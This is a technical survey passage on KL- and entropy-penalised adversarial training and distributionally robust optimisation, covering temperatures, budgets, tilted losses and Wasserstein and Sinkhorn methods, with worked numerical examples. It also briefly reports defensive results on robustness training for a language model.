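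The search need not be very precise, because the dual objective is flat at its minimum and a small error in $\eta$ has only a second-order effect. In the example, with a budget of 0.717 nats, using $\eta=1.1$ instead of 1 overstates the worst-case loss by about 0.005. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses this property in reinforcement learning, where a controller trained in simulation must cope with errors in the simulator. Its adversary tilts the distribution of the next state towards states of low value, with a separate KL budget for each combination of state and action. A small neural network proposes each temperature, and bisection on sampled next states corrects it. Kim and Sreenath prove that an error of at most $\delta$ in the inverse temperature changes the robust value by at most a constant times $\delta^2$.

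The temperature is also the rate at which the worst-case loss increases with the budget, $dW_r/dr=\eta$. At a budget of 0.006 nats in the example, another hundredth of a nat raises the loss by at most 0.1. At 1.606 nats, any further increase in the budget raises it by almost nothing.

The Gibbs distribution depends only on $f/\eta$, so an adversary with a fixed temperature weakens as the differences between losses shrink, while one with a fixed divergence budget does not. If training shrinks all five losses tenfold, an adversary at a fixed temperature of 1 behaves as it would have at a temperature of 10 on the original losses, and its divergence drops from 0.717 to 0.006 nats. An adversary with a fixed budget of 0.717 nats keeps the same distribution, and its temperature falls to 0.1.

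### When the temperature reaches zero

As $\eta$ falls to zero with finitely many perturbations, the Gibbs distribution approaches $\nu$ restricted to the perturbations with the highest loss. If those maximisers have total reference probability $\kappa$, the restricted distribution's divergence from $\nu$ is $\log(1/\kappa)$. The adversary cannot raise the expected loss further with a larger budget $r$, so the constraint is then slack and its multiplier is zero. Hu and Hong prove that the optimal temperature $\eta$ is zero exactly when the essential maximum of the loss is finite, $\kappa$ is positive and $r\ge\log(1/\kappa)$.

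In the five-loss example, the threshold is $\log 5\approx 1.609$ nats, barely above the 1.606 nats used at $\eta=0.25$. If two of the five perturbations tied for the highest loss, the threshold would be $\log 2.5\approx 0.92$ nats.

Under a continuous reference, the set of maximisers usually has zero volume, so the reference probability of inputs whose loss is within $\delta$ of the maximum shrinks to zero with $\delta$. As $\eta$ falls towards zero, $Q_\eta$ concentrates on ever smaller sets of these near-maximal inputs, and its divergence from the reference grows without bound. Every finite budget therefore corresponds to a temperature above zero.

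A continuous reference can still have $\kappa>0$ if the loss has a plateau at its maximum. Let $f$ be 1 where the model misclassifies and 0 elsewhere, and let the misclassified region fill 1% of the ball's volume. A budget of $\log 100\approx 4.6$ nats lets the adversary cause an error every time. With 1 nat, it can raise the error probability to about 36%, at a temperature of about 0.25. The worst-case error depends only on the budget and the volume of the misclassified region, so minimising that volume also minimises the worst-case error. Hu and Hong prove this for probabilities in general. The equivalence no longer holds when averaging over several inputs, because the worst-case error is not a linear function of the volume.

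Sampling can make the temperature zero even when it is positive in the exact problem. With $m$ sampled perturbations, the divergence from the uniform distribution on the sample cannot exceed $\log m$. A budget of 3 nats and ten samples ($\log 10\approx 2.3$) therefore gives $\eta=0$, and the adversary picks the sampled perturbation with the highest loss. Conversely, Kim and Sreenath note that methods that always take the worst of $m$ samples use $\log m$ nats and violate any smaller budget.

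At the other extreme, a budget of zero forces $Q=\nu$, and the dual reaches its infimum only as $\eta\to\infty$.

An unbounded loss must also have a finite exponential moment under the reference distribution at some temperature. For the loss $\delta^2$, this moment is $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\exp(\delta^2/\eta)]$. With a standard Gaussian reference, the penalised problem is infinite at temperatures of 2 or below, but every budget gives a temperature above 2 because the divergence of $Q_\eta$ grows without limit as $\eta$ falls towards 2. A budget of 0.153 nats gives $\eta=4$, and one of 8.5 nats gives $\eta\approx 2.1$. With a Laplace reference, the moment is infinite at every temperature, and Hu and Hong show that the worst-case expected loss is then infinite for any positive budget.

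### High and low temperatures

At high temperatures, expanding $\Lambda(\beta)$ around $\beta=0$ gives

$$V_\eta=\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\nu(f)}{2\eta}+O(\eta^{-2}).$$

The soft worst-case loss is then the average loss under random noise plus a penalty on how much the loss varies across the ball. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, insert this expansion into the dual and minimise over the temperature. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the loss under $\nu$, a small budget gives

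$$\eta\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2r}},\qquad W_r\approx\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]+\sigma\sqrt{2r}.$$

The penalised form thus adds a multiple of the variance, and the constrained form adds a multiple of the standard deviation. In the five-loss example, the mean is 0.96 and the variance is 1.138. At $\eta=10$, the expansion gives 1.017, while the true value of $V_{10}$ is 1.019. At $\eta=1$, it gives 1.53 instead of 1.68, and at $\eta=0.25$ it gives 3.24, which is higher than any of the losses.

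For a linear loss and a Gaussian reference, the small-budget formulas are exact at every budget. Hu and Hong show that the worst-case distribution is then a Gaussian with the same covariance and a shifted mean. If the noise has variance $s^2$ in every direction and the loss has gradient $g$, the mean shifts by $s^2g/\eta$. With a budget of $r$, the shift has length $s\sqrt{2r}$. The adversary therefore adds a deterministic step along the gradient to the random noise.

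For the low-temperature limit, let $M$ be the essential maximum of $f$. An average of $\exp(f/\eta)$ cannot exceed $\exp(M/\eta)$, so $V_\eta\le M$. For any level $m<M$, the set where $f\ge m$ has some positive probability $\kappa_m$, which gives

$$V_\eta\ge\eta\log\big(\kappa_m e^{m/\eta}\big)=m+\eta\log\kappa_m.$$

The right side tends to $m$ as $\eta\to0$. Since $m$ can be arbitrarily close to $M$, $V_\eta\to M$. If the loss is continuous and the reference distribution is uniform on the ball, the essential maximum equals the ordinary maximum, because every neighbourhood of a maximiser within the ball has positive volume. Averaging over the training data then recovers the min-max objective. Wang and colleagues also establish this limit for several other divergences.

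Whether a temperature counts as high depends on how much the loss varies over the ball, and therefore on the radius $\rho$. Wang and colleagues let both $\rho$ and $\eta$ shrink to zero and replace the loss by its linear approximation around the clean input. If $\rho/\eta\to0$, the entropy-penalised objective equals the ordinary loss plus

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2\eta}\,\mathrm{Var}_b(\nabla f\cdot b),$$

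where $b$ is uniform on the unit ball. If $\rho/\eta\to\infty$, the extra term is $\rho\|\nabla f\|_*$, the largest change in loss that the gradient permits within the radius. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the first term is $\rho^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2/(6\eta)$ and the second is $\rho\|\nabla f\|_1$. Between these extremes, with $\rho/\eta$ tending to a constant, the extra term interpolates between the two.

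### One temperature or one budget for many inputs

The inputs in a dataset can share a temperature, a budget or neither. Wang and colleagues fix $\eta$ in advance and use it for every input.

A second option gives each input its own budget $r$. The objective is then the average over inputs of $\inf_{\eta_i}\{\eta_i r+V_{\eta_i,i}\}$, where $V_{\eta,i}$ is the soft worst-case loss of input $i$. Shapiro and colleagues developed this form for a decision-maker who is unsure about the parameter of a statistical model and has a probability distribution over its possible values. For each value, an adversary picks the worst distribution within a KL budget of the model's distribution at that value, and the decision-maker averages these worst cases. Adversarial training has the same structure, with training inputs in place of parameter values and $\nu_z$ in place of the model's distribution.

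A third option limits only the average divergence across the $n$ inputs, so that the adversary can divide a common budget among them:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,\nu_i)\le r,\qquad\text{with dual}\qquad \inf_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\eta r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nV_{\eta,i}\Big\}.$$

A single constraint covers all inputs, so it has one multiplier and every input has the same temperature. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* has a constraint of this form once the transport cost is absorbed into the reference. The common temperature also follows from the rate $dW_r/dr=\eta$. If another nat of budget raised the loss more at one input than at another, the adversary could raise the overall loss by moving some of its budget to the first input.

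Suppose a dataset has two inputs, each with two equally likely perturbations. The losses are 2 and 0 at the first input, and 0.2 and 0 at the second.

| Adversary | Temperatures | KL divergences (nats) | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature of 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.328 and 0.005 | 0.936 |
| Budget of 0.328 per input | 1 and 0.1 | 0.328 and 0.328 | 0.969 |
| Average budget of 0.328 | 0.447 and 0.447 | 0.631 and 0.024 | 1.050 |

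With a shared budget, the adversary uses almost all of it on the first input, where the loss varies more. The result cannot be lower than with equal separate budgets, because an even split is one of the options. Shapiro and colleagues consider the single-multiplier version easier to compute. It removes the separate search for each input, although each input still needs the logarithm of an inner average.

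With a linear loss and Gaussian noise, a fixed or shared temperature gives the adversary a step of length $s^2\|g_i\|/\eta$, so it moves inputs further where the loss is steeper. With a separate budget for each input, every step has length $s\sqrt{2r}$. This is closer to standard adversarial training, which gives every input the same radius.

### Penalty and constraint during training

For a fixed model, a penalty and a constraint are two descriptions of the same adversary. Training changes the losses, and with them the correspondence between budgets and temperatures. Let $F_\eta(\theta)$ be the average soft worst-case loss over the dataset. Training with a shared budget solves

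$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\eta\ge0}\;\{\eta r+F_\eta(\theta)\}.$$

The gradient in $\theta$ at the optimal temperature is the loss gradient averaged over the Gibbs distributions, just as for the fixed-temperature objective. The gradient of a Gibbs-averaged loss has an extra covariance term when $\eta$ is fixed. $W_r$ is also a Gibbs-averaged loss, but here $\eta$ adjusts to keep the divergence at $r$, which cancels that term. In the earlier example with losses of 2 and 0, raising the lower loss to 0.5 reduced the Gibbs-averaged loss at a fixed temperature of 1. With a fixed budget of 0.328 nats, the weights stay at 0.881 and 0.119, the temperature falls to 0.75, and the worst-case loss rises from 1.76 to 1.82.

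Suppose $\theta^*$ and $\eta^*>0$ together minimise the joint objective. Then $\theta^*$ also minimises $F_{\eta^*}$, since $\eta^*r$ does not depend on the model. Every solution with a shared budget and a positive temperature is therefore a solution of penalised training at some fixed temperature, even for a non-convex network.

The converse can fail. Suppose that training must choose between three models, each with two equally likely perturbations of a single input:

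| Losses at the two perturbations | $V_\eta$ at $\eta=1.5$ | $W_r$ at $r=0.01$ | $W_r$ at $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.65 and 1.25 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 1.082 |
| 0 and 1.6 | 1.004 | 0.913 | 1.152 |

Penalised training at $\eta=1.5$ selects the model with losses 0.65 and 1.25, which training with a fixed budget never selects. For budgets below about 0.032 nats, the model with losses 0 and 1.6 has the lowest worst-case loss, and for larger budgets the constant model does.

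Hu and Hong show that the joint objective is convex in the model and the temperature together if the loss is convex in $\theta$. If the loss is also differentiable, the converse also holds, so a minimiser of $F_\eta$ solves the constrained problem whose budget equals the average divergence at that minimiser. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, but gradient training searches for stationary points, and the correspondence holds in both directions for these. In particular, a stationary point of $F_\eta$ is also stationary for the joint objective with the matching budget.

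When each input has its own budget, the solution corresponds to penalised training with a different temperature for each input, and nobody knows those temperatures before training ends. A single penalty with a common $\eta$ gives the same solution only if all the temperatures are equal.

Even with a shared budget, finding the temperature during training takes some care. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* warns that gradient estimates for the multiplier become unstable when it is small. Its algorithm instead searches over the multiplier in an outer loop and retrains the model for each value, with guarantees for convex losses. The paper also suggests a practical alternative, which is to fix the multiplier and tune it like any other setting. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) combines the budget with a small fixed penalty $\eta_0$ per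 nat. The total temperature is then $\eta_0$ plus the multiplier, so it cannot fall below $\eta_0$. In the five-loss example with $\eta_0=0.25$, an adversary would use only 1.606 nats of a 1.7-nat budget.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of setting the multiplier, also with a small fixed penalty. Their adversary reweights training examples instead of perturbations, but the dual has the same form. They trained the language model Mistral-7B and measured how often four kinds of attack got it to comply with harmful requests. The average success rate was 44.1% without reweighting, 53.6% with the multiplier fixed at 5, 36.9% when training adjusted it by gradient steps starting from 5, and 20.6% when bisection solved for it on every minibatch. The multiplier found by bisection quickly fell well below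 5, so part of its advantage may come from a lower temperature rather than from adapting to each batch. The test also used only 40 harmful requests. The budget still needed tuning, because attacks succeeded least often at about 0.1 nats and more often at larger budgets.

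## Perturbing inputs, reweighting examples, and paying for distance

The Gibbs formula holds for any reference distribution, but the distribution's support limits what the adversary can do. In adversarial training, the reference distribution covers the ball around each input, and the adversary shifts probability towards harmful perturbations. If it covers only the training examples, the adversary can only change their weights. Another kind of adversary can move an input any distance, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance. Researchers call all of these methods distributionally robust, and all can produce exponential weights, but they protect a model against different changes to the data.

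### Changing the weights of examples

Let the reference be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ training examples probability $1/n$, and write $f_i$ for the loss on example $i$. An adversary that pays $\eta$ per nat then chooses the weights $q_i$ and achieves the value

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(f_i/\eta)}{\sum_j\exp(f_j/\eta)},\qquad \eta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp(f_i/\eta)\Big).$$

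In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) study models that minimise this value, a method they call tilted empirical risk minimisation. Their tilt $t$ equals $1/\eta$. They also use negative tilts, which suppress outliers by giving high-loss examples less weight.

The adversarial training objective averages $\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\nu_i}[\exp(f/\eta)]$ over the examples, whereas the tilted objective takes the logarithm after averaging over the examples. In adversarial training, the adversary perturbs the inputs but cannot change an example's weight of $1/n$. The adversary in the tilted objective can only reweight the examples.

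Suppose a dataset has two examples, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3. Each example has one permitted perturbation, which raises the loss to 3 for the first and 0.4 for the second. For the adversary over perturbations, let the reference distribution give the clean and perturbed versions of each example equal probability.

| Adversary | Probability on the input with loss 3 | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reweights the examples, $\eta=1$ | 0 | 0.205 |
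| Chooses a distribution over perturbations, $\eta=1$ | 0.474 | 1.356 |
| Chooses the worst perturbation of each example | 0.500 | 1.700 |

The reweighting adversary cannot reach the loss of 3 at any temperature. Its objective cannot exceed 0.3, the larger of the two clean losses, because a distribution with any mass on a perturbed input has infinite KL divergence from the training set. For the same reason, Sinha and colleagues recommend divergences such as KL when the possible inputs are fixed, and Wasserstein distances for robustness to unseen inputs.

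A further limitation of reweighting is that it doesn't change which classifier has the lowest error. Hu and Hong's result for probabilities also applies to a classifier's error rate over the training examples, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. With a budget of 0.1 nats, for example, an adversary can raise an error rate of 5% to about 17% and one of 10% to about 26%, but their order stays the same. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) reach this conclusion in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

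Training uses a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, so the adversary does affect the fitted model. Since the logarithm is increasing, minimising the tilted objective is the same as minimising the average of $\exp(f_i/\eta)$, which is ordinary training with a steeper loss. For a two-class model with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the correct class, a temperature of 1 gives $1+e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss used in boosting plus a constant. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for an adversary with a fixed budget, and warn that a steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers but does not generally make its classifications robust to a shift in the data.

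These results concern a single error rate over all examples, but tilting can still help with other goals. Li and colleagues apply it to fairness between subgroups and to datasets with rare classes. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that a small positive tilt reduces the variance of the losses across examples. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) analyses the gap between the tilted loss on a training set and the ordinary expected loss on new data.

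### Paying for distance

The adversary can reach new inputs without a hard boundary if moving them has a cost. Let $c(x,z)$ be the cost of moving an input from $x$ to $z$, with $c(x,x)=0$. A common choice is half the squared distance. A transport budget $\tau$ limits the average cost over the dataset, so the adversary may move one input a long way if it leaves others almost in place.

Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the budget. The adversary can then treat each input separately, because the loss and the cost are both averages over inputs. It sends $x$ to the point with the highest loss after subtracting the cost, which gives the Wasserstein dual:

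$$\sup_{P':\,W_c(P',P)\le\tau}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[f]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\tau+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\varphi_\lambda(x)]\big\},\qquad \varphi_\lambda(x)=\sup_z\{f(z)-\lambda c(x,z)\}.$$

Here $W_c$ is the least average cost of transporting $P$ to $P'$. If the cost $c$ is zero inside a ball and infinite outside it, $\varphi_\lambda$ becomes the maximum over the ball, as in min-max training.

For a neural network, finding $\varphi_\lambda$ is still a non-concave maximisation in general. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by fixing a large penalty $\lambda$ in advance instead of a budget. If the gradient of the loss $f$ with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$. The penalty term $\lambda c(x,z)$, where $c$ is half the squared distance, curves upwards at rate $\lambda$. When $\lambda>L$, the difference $f(z)-\lambda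 c(x,z)$ is therefore strongly concave in $z$, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent from the clean input converges to it quickly. Training alternates this search with gradient steps on the model at the perturbed inputs, and takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

The condition excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions. They also prove that the average squared gradient of the training objective falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, down to a floor set by the accuracy of the inner search. For a given search accuracy, this floor is proportional to $1/(\lambda-L)$, so the guarantee weakens as the penalty $\lambda$ falls towards the curvature bound $L$.

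A large penalty $\lambda$ on distance corresponds to a small perturbation budget. Take the one-dimensional loss $1-\cos z$, whose curvature is at most 1, and a clean input at $z=1$. As $\lambda$ falls to 1, the optimal perturbed input moves out to about 1.93, where half the squared distance from the clean input is 0.44. That quantity is 2.29 at the loss's peak, $z=\pi$, and reaching the peak requires a $\lambda$ below 1, for which the guarantee no longer holds. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness, and Wang and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to large perturbations.

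The method does provide a certificate, because $\lambda\tau+\mathbb{E}[\varphi_\lambda]$ is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for any penalty $\lambda$ and budget $\tau$. When $\lambda>L$, this bound is computable even for a network whose exact worst-case loss over a ball is intractable.

### Adding entropy to the transport plan

Sinkhorn DRO combines a transport cost with an entropy penalty. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* defines the Sinkhorn discrepancy between the data distribution $\hat P$ and a perturbed distribution $P'$ as

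$$W_\varepsilon(\hat P,P')=\inf_{\gamma}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\gamma}[c(x,z)]+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\hat P\otimes\nu)\big\},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over transport plans from $\hat P$ to $P'$. The product $\hat P\otimes\nu$ is the plan that sends every input to the same distribution $\nu$, wherever the input started. The entropy term therefore pulls each input towards $\nu$, while the transport cost keeps it near its starting point. The reference $\nu$ may be a probability distribution or simply volume on the whole input space.

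The adversary maximises the expected loss subject to $W_\varepsilon(\hat P,P')\le\tau$. Write $\gamma_x$ for the distribution of perturbed inputs that start at $x$. The constraint is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\gamma_x}\Big[c(x,z)+\varepsilon\log\frac{d\gamma_x}{d\nu}(z)\Big]\le\tau.$$

With a multiplier $\lambda$ on this constraint, the problem for each $x$ is to maximise

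$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma_x}[f(z)-\lambda c(x,z)]-\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_x\,\|\,\nu).$$

This is the entropy-penalised problem with the loss replaced by $f-\lambda c$ and a temperature of $\lambda\varepsilon$. The Gibbs formula gives both the worst-case density and the dual:

$$\frac{d\gamma_x}{d\nu}(z)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{f(z)-\lambda c(x,z)}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big),$$

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\tau+\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{f(z)-\lambda c(x,z)}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

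The multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the transport budget $\tau$. Each nat of relative entropy uses up $\varepsilon$ of that budget, so the adversary gives up $\lambda\varepsilon$ in loss per nat, and the temperature is therefore $\eta=\lambda\varepsilon$.

The density also factors into $\exp(f(z)/(\lambda\varepsilon))$ and $\exp(-c(x,z)/\varepsilon)$. The price $\lambda$ cancels from the second factor, so $\varepsilon$ alone sets how quickly probability falls off with distance. Normalising that factor gives a reference distribution $\nu_x$ centred on each input, which is Gaussian with variance $\varepsilon$ in every direction if $c$ is half the squared distance and $\nu$ is volume. In terms of $\nu_x$, the constraint becomes

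$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_x\,\|\,\nu_x)\le\frac{\bar\tau}{\varepsilon},\qquad \bar\tau=\tau+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\big[e^{-c(x,z)/\varepsilon}\big].$$

Sinkhorn DRO therefore trains against an adversary with a KL budget of $\bar\tau/\varepsilon$ shared across inputs and a soft reference distribution instead of a uniform one over a ball. If $\bar\tau=0$, the adversary can only add random noise from $\nu_x$, and if $\bar\tau<0$, no distribution satisfies the constraint.

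The original budget $\tau$ is hard to interpret as a distance. For 32 by 32 pixel colour images, with half the squared distance as cost, volume as $\nu$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the correction to the budget is about $-42.5$, so no distribution satisfies a budget of $\tau=42$. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) tune the corrected budget $\bar\tau$ directly in *Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets*.

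The text of one application paper, *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (Wang and Xie, 2022), states that the worst-case density is proportional to $\exp((f-\lambda c)/\varepsilon)$. The paper's displayed equation instead multiplies $\exp(f/(\lambda\varepsilon))$ by the kernel $\exp(-c/\varepsilon)$, which gives $\lambda\varepsilon$ in the denominator. The original Sinkhorn paper and the 2024 application also have $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the version in the text is a slip. It is correct only when $\lambda=1$. For other values of $\lambda$, the density's peaks are in the right places but have the wrong width.

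### A linear loss and a curved one

Suppose the loss is $g\cdot z$, the cost is half the squared distance and $\nu$ is volume on the whole space. The reference $\nu_x$ is then Gaussian, and because the loss is linear, the adversary only shifts its mean, by $\varepsilon g/\eta$. Since $\eta=\lambda\varepsilon$, the worst-case distribution for each input $x$ is a Gaussian with mean $x+g/\lambda$ and variance $\varepsilon$ in every direction. Without the entropy term, the adversary would move $x$ to exactly $x+g/\lambda$.

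The dual objective is then the average loss plus $\lambda\bar\tau+\|g\|^2/(2\lambda)$. It is smallest at $\lambda=\|g\|/\sqrt{2\bar\tau}$, where the worst-case loss exceeds the average by $\|g\|\sqrt{2\bar\tau}$. With $\|g\|=3$ and $\bar\tau=0.02$, $\lambda$ is 15, the mean moves by 0.2 and the loss rises by 0.6.

On an image with 3,072 values, $\varepsilon=0.01$ adds noise with a typical length of $\sqrt{3072\times0.01}\approx5.5$, far larger than the adversarial shift of 0.2. Reducing the noise to a length of 0.2 requires $\varepsilon\approx0.000013$, which makes the temperature $\lambda\varepsilon$ about 0.0002. The noise averages out in a linear loss but generally not in a network's loss, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ affects training.

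With the quadratic loss $a\|z\|^2/2$, the worst-case distribution is still Gaussian, with mean $\lambda x/(\lambda-a)$ and variance $\varepsilon\lambda/(\lambda-a)$. This distribution exists only if $\lambda>a$, which is also the curvature condition of Sinha and colleagues. Adding entropy does not remove the condition here because the loss grows as fast as the transport cost. For the bounded loss $1-\cos z$, the Sinkhorn density exists for every $\lambda>0$, including values below the curvature bound of 1.

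### Discrete and continuous worst cases

With $\lambda$ fixed, the temperature $\lambda\varepsilon$ falls to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, and the soft maximum of $f-\lambda c$ approaches the ordinary maximum over the support of $\nu$. If that support is the whole input space, the Sinkhorn dual becomes the Wasserstein dual in this limit.

With $n$ training examples, a Wasserstein worst-case distribution needs at most $n+1$ points. Each example moves to a single point, except that one may have to be split between two points to use up the budget exactly. The Sinkhorn worst case instead covers the whole support of $\nu$ whenever $\varepsilon$ and the optimal multiplier on the budget constraint are positive. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) illustrates the difference with two data points in the plane and a loss equal to the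 squared distance from the origin. The Wasserstein worst case consists of two points, while the Sinkhorn worst case with a standard Gaussian reference is a smooth density that shifts towards the reference as $\varepsilon$ grows.

*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* presents its continuous worst-case distribution as a possible advantage, since many real quantities, such as demand or asset returns, have continuous distributions. This is a good reason to prefer a continuous worst case when the uncertainty is about how nature generates the data, but a weaker one when the concern is an attacker, who can submit exactly the most damaging input. A continuous distribution is still useful for generating stress tests, and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtains one by sampling while training the model.

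Cescon and colleagues also study the Sinkhorn ambiguity set, which contains all distributions within a given Sinkhorn discrepancy of the data. They take $\nu$ to be a probability distribution, so the relative entropy is never negative. For a fixed budget $\tau$, the Sinkhorn set therefore lies inside the corresponding transport set and shrinks as $\varepsilon$ increases. In the limit of infinite $\varepsilon$, it contains only $\nu$ if the average cost of sending the data to $\nu$ is within the budget, and is otherwise empty.

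The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. This holds because mixing the best transport plans for two members gives a plan whose transport cost is the average of their costs and whose relative entropy is no higher than the average of theirs. The original Sinkhorn paper already noted this convexity. Cescon and colleagues newly show that the set is weakly compact, meaning that every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to a member of the set. The adversary therefore attains its best value for any bounded continuous loss. Weak compactness also helps to justify exchanging minimisation and maximisation, which Cescon and colleagues use to turn safety constraints for a control system into a convex problem.

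The theorem requires the average cost from the data to some fixed point to be finite, and the cost to grow at least as fast as a power of a suitable distance. Half the squared distance meets the growth condition up to a constant factor, which doesn't matter here. The theorem does not directly cover the hard perturbation sets of adversarial training, because a cost that is zero throughout a ball violates that condition.

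### Moving inputs and changing their weights

A Sinkhorn adversary cannot change the total weight of a training example, because every transport plan starts from the same data distribution. By Jensen's inequality, moving the logarithm in the Sinkhorn dual outside the average over examples cannot lower the value. The result is the dual of a KL-constrained adversary whose reference is the whole dataset blurred by the kernels $\nu_x$. This adversary can shift probability between examples as well as between perturbations.

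Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, combine reweighting and movement in a different way. The adversary first changes the weights of the examples, which turns $P$ into an intermediate distribution $P'$, and then transports $P'$ to $Q$. The divergence is the lowest total cost of the two steps:

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{P'}\big\{D(P'\,\|\,P)+W_c(P',Q)\big\}.$$

Here $D$ can be the KL divergence or one of many others. In the KL case, with multiplier $\lambda$ and budget $\tau$, the best transport replaces the loss at each example by $\varphi_\lambda(x)$, just as in Wasserstein DRO. Choosing the weights is then a Gibbs problem at temperature $\lambda$, and the dual is

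$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda\tau+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\exp(\varphi_\lambda(x)/\lambda)]\big\}.$$

The exponential weights here apply to examples, and each example still moves to a single worst point. Sinkhorn DRO instead weights the examples equally and puts exponential weights on the points each example could move to.

In the two-example dataset, suppose that only the listed perturbations are possible and that they have zero transport cost. Transport then raises the losses to 3 and 0.4. At $\lambda=1$, reweighting gives the first example probability 0.931, and the penalised objective is 2.38. The min-max value is lower, at 1.70, because min-max training gives the second example half the weight even though attacks barely affect it. Moving weight to the first example helps if that example is truly vulnerable, but hurts if its high loss comes from a wrong label.

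Birrell and Ebrahimi added this reweighting to several existing adversarial training methods. They report that performance against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, improved by 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100. The reweighting added little computation because it uses losses that the attack has already produced.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, ask how well a finite training set represents the robust problem for the whole population. For transport alone, let $\beta$ be an upper bound on the loss and $D_n$ a measure of the complexity of the model class. The probability that the best robust loss on $n$ examples exceeds its population counterpart by at least $2D_n+u$ is at most

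$$\exp(-2nu^2/\beta^2),$$

and the same bound holds for falling short by that much. With 50,000 examples, a loss of at most 5 and $u=0.05$, it is about 0.00005. The difficult part is $D_n$, which tends to zero with more data under suitable assumptions but can be large for a big network.

These are the first such guarantees to cover soft boundaries, which let an attack leave the ball but impose a penalty that grows with the distance beyond it. They are also the first to cover transport combined with reweighting. The guarantees for that combination apply only to classification and have additional terms, including one that depends on how common each class is. The inequalities compare the best achievable robust losses, so they do not show that gradient training will find a model that attains them. They also do not cover Sinkhorn DRO, where the entropy penalty applies to the transport plan itself.

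## How far the soft worst case lies from the true worst case

The soft worst-case loss $V_\eta$ always lies between the average loss over the reference distribution and the largest loss $M$ in the perturbation set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]\;\le\;V_\eta\;\le\;M.$$

Both inequalities follow from the penalised problem. An adversary that keeps $Q=\nu$ incurs no penalty and achieves the average loss, so its best value $V_\eta$ is at least the average loss. No distribution has an expected loss above $M$, and the penalty can only lower the objective, so $V_\eta$ is at most $M$. As the temperature $\eta$ rises, the penalty on every distribution other than $\nu$ grows, so $V_\eta$ falls from $M$ towards the average loss.

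$V_\eta$ can therefore understate the damage an attacker could do, but never overstate it. The shortfall $M-V_\eta$ depends on the temperature and on how much of the reference distribution lies near the worst input, so for images it depends heavily on the number of pixels.

### Finitely many perturbations

With $m$ equally likely perturbations, putting all the probability on the worst one uses $\log m$ nats. The adversary then achieves $M-\eta\log m$, so

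$$0\le M-V_\eta\le\eta\log m.$$

*Penalty-Based Smoothing and Accelerated Inertial Dynamics for Convex Supremum Optimization* (2026) gives the same constant, $\log m$. In the example with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3, the shortfall at $\eta=1$ is 1.32 and the bound is 1.61. At $\eta=0.25$ both are 0.402, because the worst perturbation then dominates the average of the exponentials.

The bound on the shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of perturbations. With a million perturbations, the shortfall is at most $13.8\eta$, so a temperature of $\eta = 0.007$ keeps it below 0.1 nats.

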